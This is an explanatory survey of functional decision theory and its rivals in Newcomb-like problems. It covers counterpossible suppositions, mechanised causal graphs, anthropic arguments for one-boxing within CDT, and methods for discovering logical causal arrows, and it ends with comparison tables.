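Ideally, FDT would have an operation that makes any mathematical sentence true and works out what else would change. Nobody knows how to define one, so Yudkowsky and Soares start from a ready-made graph. The agent's model includes variables for the values of many functions, and she can be unsure of a value she has not yet calculated. Suppose an FDT agent is nearly certain that she will one-box, and so nearly certain that the box is full. Intervening on F also explains why she doesn't switch to two-boxing for the extra $1,000. To evaluate two-boxing, she sets F to 0, and in that hypothetical the box is probably empty.

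Schwarz raises two further difficulties in *On Functional Decision Theory*. First, an agent who supposes that F has a false value presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that F does not have that value. She would then be certain of some premises but reject what follows from them, which breaks the laws of probability. Second, if her function also gives an output in some unrelated problem, nothing determines whether that output stays the same when she supposes that her output here is different. If it changes, she may choose an act here because of its advantages in the other problem.

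### Which algorithm is "the agent's algorithm"?

The phrase "the agent's algorithm" can be read rigidly, as the particular function that the agent actually computes, or non-rigidly, as whichever algorithm she has in the situation we are imagining. Only the rigid reading leads to impossible suppositions. The phrase "the number of planets" is ambiguous in the same way. The number eight could not have been odd, but the number of planets could have been, because there could have been seven. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, points out that FDT's defenders use "the agent's algorithm" rigidly. On the non-rigid reading, "If my algorithm recommended two-boxing" is an ordinary supposition, because the agent could have had a different algorithm.

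Kocurek, who favors CDT, thinks the non-rigid reading still yields the verdicts FDT's defenders want in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus. That reading also suits most people better, since hardly anyone knows which function describes their own decisions. An agent has to make the impossible supposition only if she is certain that she would run this same function whatever its output, a condition Kocurek calls "Counterfactual Robustness". A person might nearly meet it after years of therapy or a series of brain scans. An artificial agent that can read its own source code might meet it more easily, and such agents were the original motivation for FDT.

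Even then, Kocurek regards the problem as solvable. Some philosophical accounts of counterpossibles use impossible worlds, and some add variables for necessary facts to causal models, as FDT does with F. On Kocurek's account, people who suppose something impossible reinterpret the words they use to state it. This helps with Schwarz's worry about probability, because the agent can mean something different by "not" and "and" than the theorist who describes her does. She may accept both a sentence and its negation in her own language while her degrees of belief, as the theorist describes them, still obey the usual laws of probability. Kocurek grants that this is not a complete theory, because context determines which reinterpretations are reasonable.

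The drawback of the non-rigid reading is that it links only the systems that would have differed if the agent had, whereas the rigid reading links all systems that compute the function. This drawback does not appear in the Newcomb case. The non-rigid reading turns F back into K, so the agent supposes that she has different code. A predictor who copied her code would have copied the different code, so the prediction changes as FDT requires. But if the human calculator had multiplied instead of adding, the alien calculator would still have added. Similarly, if two players in a prisoner's dilemma arrived at the same decision function independently, one of them can suppose that her algorithm is different without supposing anything about the other's.

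A critic of FDT objected in 2026 that the theory is still so underspecified that it makes almost no recommendations. A realistic predictor runs a program that merely resembles the agent's, and there seems to be no fact about what that program would output if, impossibly, the agent's function had a different value. Using probabilities instead, by asking what the agent would expect if she learned that her algorithm one-boxes, turns FDT into a kind of EDT. A gene that correlates with one-boxing would then count in favor of one-boxing. Considering only correlations with other algorithms doesn't help, because the smoking lesion case can be modified so that an algorithm checks for the lesion, damages the health of anyone who has it and makes them more likely to smoke.

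The objection is much weaker if the predictor runs an exact copy on the same input, because a function cannot have two values for one input. Exact copies are also the clearest case for merging. So someone who prefers the merged variable because FDT is vague about approximate copies still has to decide which of those copies to merge.

### Supposing that one is a different kind of agent

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz questions why FDT needs the agent to suppose a mathematical falsehood. He suggests that she could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a given act in the present problem. Some possible agents one-box and others two-box, so she can consistently suppose that she is either kind. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the expected payoffs are the same as under FDT and favor one-boxing. The predictor's output and hers stay separate, since the predictor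 can misjudge her and she can act out of character.

This resembles Kocurek's non-rigid reading, but the supposition concerns her disposition in one problem, not her whole algorithm. It is also narrower than FDT's supposition, which concerns everyone who uses the theory. Schwarz shows why this difference matters with a case called Procreation. Someone is deciding whether to have a child, knowing that it would make his life miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might never have existed, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore tells him to have the child. If he supposes only that *he* is the kind of person who remains childless, his father's decision stays the same and he can avoid the misery.

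An analyst couldn't reach FDT's answer by merging the two generations' choices, because the father's decision affects whether the son exists to make a decision. This causal path leaves the cluster and returns to it, as in transparent Newcomb.

Schwarz offers the new supposition as a repair to FDT, but he doesn't accept the advice that follows from it. On his view, someone already facing a blackmailer should pay a trivial sum to avoid ruin, even if the kind of person who refuses is rarely threatened, because it is too late to avoid the threat. He accepts that an engineer designing an agent should take such effects into account. A two-boxer can likewise accept that the engineer should consider the effects of a disposition to one-box.

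The word "kind" also doesn't specify when the agent acquired the disposition. If she became the one-boxing kind a minute ago, the predictor would not have known. The supposition favors one-boxing only if she already had the disposition when the predictor examined her.

### Decision rules as variables

MacDermott and colleagues use *mechanised* causal graphs, which give each ordinary variable a second variable, its mechanism, that determines how it responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the rule to the act and to the predictor's way of predicting, which determines the prediction. The act and the prediction remain separate variables, and either can vary while the rule stays the same.

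These graphs can be used to compare decision theories by which variable the agent considers and what she does with it. Conditioning on a variable means treating its value as evidence, as EDT does. In the updateless theories, the agent sets aside what she has observed.

| Theory | What the agent does | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Sets the act | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
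| EDT | Conditions on the act | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Sets the rule | One-box | One-box | Defect |
| Updateless EDT | Conditions on the rule | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |
| FDT | Sets the rule, counting logical links as causal | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT recommends one-boxing using only ordinary physical causation, because a change in the agent's rule would have changed the prediction. Researchers could estimate the effect of each decision rule on payoffs, which the theory requires, by assigning rules to agents at random and recording how much they receive.

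Updateless CDT, however, recommends defecting against a twin, because setting one player's rule leaves her twin's unchanged, even though both rules are caused by the same source code. A merged variable leads to one-boxing and to cooperation by the same calculation, because it does not show whether the cause of one output affects the other output or merely shares an origin with it. An analyst who thinks an agent should one-box but defect against her twin could not express that view with merged variables.

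FDT gets cooperation by adding a logical arrow from the agent's rule to her twin's. There is no known way to discover such arrows, which MacDermott and colleagues call FDT's "epistemic problem". They suggest that updateless EDT is an adequate substitute, because it needs only observed correlations and seems to disagree with FDT only in problems that philosophers consider doubtful, such as the smoking lesion. But the smoking lesion matters for deciding what to merge, because in that problem a theory has to distinguish a second run of the agent's computation from something merely correlated with it.

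Timing also limits updateless CDT, because the rule the agent sets has to be K, the code the predictor copied, and not the policy she has when she reaches for the boxes.

### Not knowing which run one is

CDT can recommend one-boxing even if the agent sets only a physical output. Suppose the simulation has the same experiences as the agent, so she cannot tell which one she is. Her choice determines whether the predictor fills the box if she is the simulation, but only whether she takes the extra $1,000 if she is the agent. Assume that in both runs she wants the agent outside the simulation to get as much money as possible. She sets one output and the code determines the other, so her payoffs are as follows.

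| Code and choice | If she is the agent | If she is the simulation | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing code, she one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One-boxing code, she two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $0 | $500,500 |
| Two-boxing code, she one-boxes | $0 | $1,001,000 | $500,500 |
| Two-boxing code, she two-boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

One-boxing is better by $499,500 whichever code she has. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) give this figure for the argument in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* One-boxing remains better as long as she thinks there is at least a 0.1% chance that she is the simulation.

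This is almost the opposite of merging, because the agent never sets both outputs and her calculation depends on the split settings, which supply the payoffs of $0 and $1,001,000. Cooper and colleagues draw the same contrast with FDT, in which one decision influences both the act and the prediction. A causal decision theorist can therefore one-box without giving up one-run interventions or claiming to control a computer that finished running yesterday.

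The argument instead depends on two assumptions about the simulation. First, the simulated agent must care about more than what happens to her inside the computer, or she has no reason to fill a box for someone else. Second, the simulation must be something that the agent could be. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating a person's thoughts. On a functionalist view, which holds that consciousness depends on how a system works and not on its material, the simulation would be conscious and unable to tell that it was not the real participant. A critic can stipulate that the simulation is not conscious and that the agent knows that she is conscious. But if that knowledge affects her reasoning, she has an input that the simulation lacks, and the simulation is no longer a faithful copy of her run.

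Neal limits the argument to predictors who simulate the agent. A predictor who relies on statistical patterns among people could be accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing without simulating anyone's thoughts. Neal thinks two-boxing is correct in such cases, and concludes that CDT gives the right answer with or without simulation. If a predictor runs several unreliable simulations, the best choice may be to decide at random.

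### When the argument generalizes

Cooper and colleagues ask how far this approach can go. Their standard is the *ex ante* optimal policy, the one with the highest expected utility as judged before the problem begins. They calculate that utility as EDT does, so adopting a policy counts as evidence about everything that depends on it. In Newcomb's problem, the optimal policy is to one-box.

A *dependence function* describes how something else's behavior varies with the agent's policy. For example, it might give the probability that her twin cooperates for each probability that she does. A policy is compatible with CDT if, when the agent expects to follow it everywhere else, no available act has a better expected effect than the acts it prescribes. The main result is that if every dependence function is differentiable, so that it has a well-defined rate of change at every policy, there is a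 way to assign beliefs about which run one is such that a policy π is compatible with CDT exactly when

∂E[*u* | π] / ∂π(*a*) ≤ 0 for every act *a*.

Here E[*u* | π] is the *ex ante* expected utility of π, and the derivative measures how fast that utility changes as the agent shifts her policy toward act *a*. Every *ex ante* optimal policy meets this condition, because otherwise a small shift would raise expected utility. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the expected payoff always rises with the probability of one-boxing, so only the policy of one-boxing with certainty meets the condition.

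The result has several limits:

- **Other policies may qualify too.** In a variation on the twin dilemma, an agent's twin must decide twice without remembering the first time, and the twin counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. For one dependence function, the agent can always defect, cooperate about 36% of the time or cooperate about 88% of the time. All three are compatible with CDT. The last is *ex ante* optimal, but cooperating 36% of the time is the worst policy of all.
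- **The beliefs may not correspond to literal simulations.** A fixed number of simulations can reproduce a dependence function exactly only if it is a polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients. If it is merely continuous, simulations can approximate it as closely as one likes.
- **Sudden jumps can defeat the approach.** An example of a jump is a predictor who fills the box only for agents who are completely certain to one-box. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one problem with a discontinuous dependence function, the only optimal policy is incompatible with CDT under any reasonable beliefs about which run one is. "Reasonable" beliefs take seriously the possibility of being an exact copy and give no weight to situations that cannot occur.
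- **Random choices must be independent.** Once the policies are settled, each thing that depends on the agent's policy must randomise afresh every time it acts. Cooper and colleagues show that they cannot drop this assumption.

Cooper and colleagues leave open what mechanism connects the agent's policy to the things that depend on it. They note that if a predictor reads the agent's genes, one-boxing is still optimal by the evidential standard, although an ordinary CDT agent would not commit to it at any time after her birth. To justify one-boxing in that case, the agent would have to treat herself as possibly located in a prediction made without running her algorithm, which is the same overreach as merging smoking with cancer. The argument that she might be the simulation is convincing if the predictor actually runs one, but is otherwise a mathematical device.

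### Finding the logical arrows

FDT would be better justified if an agent could discover the causal graph it uses instead of assuming it. Researchers can often infer ordinary causal graphs from patterns of independence, such as two variables that are correlated but become independent once a third is known. *Operationalizing FDT*, the 2026 post that describes the button problem, proposes doing the same for logical facts. The agent starts with an intuitive guess at the graph, checks whether her probabilities for the logical facts show the independence that the graph implies, and revises the graph if they don't.

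The method works only if the agent is uncertain about what her algorithm outputs. If she already knows, that fact has probability 1 and cannot correlate with anything. The post suggests returning to an earlier state of her beliefs or checking whether the shortest arguments for two facts overlap. It also offers four versions of an intervention on a logical fact, depending on whether the agent cuts the arrows into it and whether she forgets what she has observed downstream of it. All four favor one-boxing when the box is opaque, because she has observed nothing downstream.

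We can try the method on F, A and S. Suppose the agent is unsure of F, and independent faults sometimes make either run's output differ from F. The outputs A and S are then correlated, but once we know F, we can learn nothing more about S from A. This pattern fits FDT's graph, which has arrows from F to both outputs, but it also fits a chain of arrows from A to F to S, in which the agent's physical act would change the prediction.

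Faults can reveal the direction of the arrows. Let E record whether a stray particle has flipped the agent's output. E and F are unrelated until we know A. Once we know that the agent two-boxed, F must be 0 if no particle interfered. This pattern requires arrows from both E and F into A, so it rules out the chain. The evidence for FDT's arrows comes from cases in which a run goes wrong, which a two-valued merged variable leaves out. If no run ever went wrong, F, A and S would always match and the method could not distinguish the graphs. The method also cannot determine whether the upstream variable is F or K, since the code would show the same pattern across a population of agents.

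The post's author acknowledges that several graphs can fit the same probabilities and hopes that a rich enough set of facts will narrow them down. The author is also unsure whether the intuitions behind one-boxing are about logical causes or just about evidence.

Merging the runs also creates a risk of double counting, as the Sleeping Beauty problem shows. An experimenter tosses a coin and wakes a sleeper once on heads or twice on tails, and she never remembers an earlier waking. At each waking she can bet on tails. Because tails lets her collect twice, she breaks even by risking $2 for every $1 she could win. If she considers tails twice as likely because it involves more wakings, and also counts her decision as placing both bets, she counts the second waking twice and will risk up to $4 for every $1. A CDT agent avoids this because she counts her decision as placing only one bet. An FDT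 agent counts both, so *Operationalizing FDT* has her never update her probabilities on observations. Someone who merges the bets needs a similar precaution.

The table compares these models with the merged variable, for an opaque box and a predictor who faithfully simulates the agent.

| Model | What the agent sets | Can the outputs differ? | Recommendation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-valued merged variable | Both outputs together | No | One-box | Needs separate reasons to cluster the runs and to exclude split settings |
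| Function-value node | The value of her decision function | Yes | One-box | Supposes a mathematical falsehood and assumes the graph |
| Non-rigid "my algorithm" | Which algorithm she has | Yes | One-box | Supposes a different past and doesn't link agents who are alike independently |
| Kind of agent | Her disposition in this problem | Yes | One-box | Shows which disposition pays, which a two-boxer already accepts |
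| Decision rule with physical causation | Her rule, before the prediction | Yes | One-box | Recommends defecting against a twin |
| CDT with uncertainty about which run she is | One output, without knowing which | Yes | One-box | Needs a simulation she could be, with a stake in the real payoff |
| Logical causal graph | A logical fact about her algorithm | Yes | One-box | Starts from an intuitive graph and forbids updating on observations |
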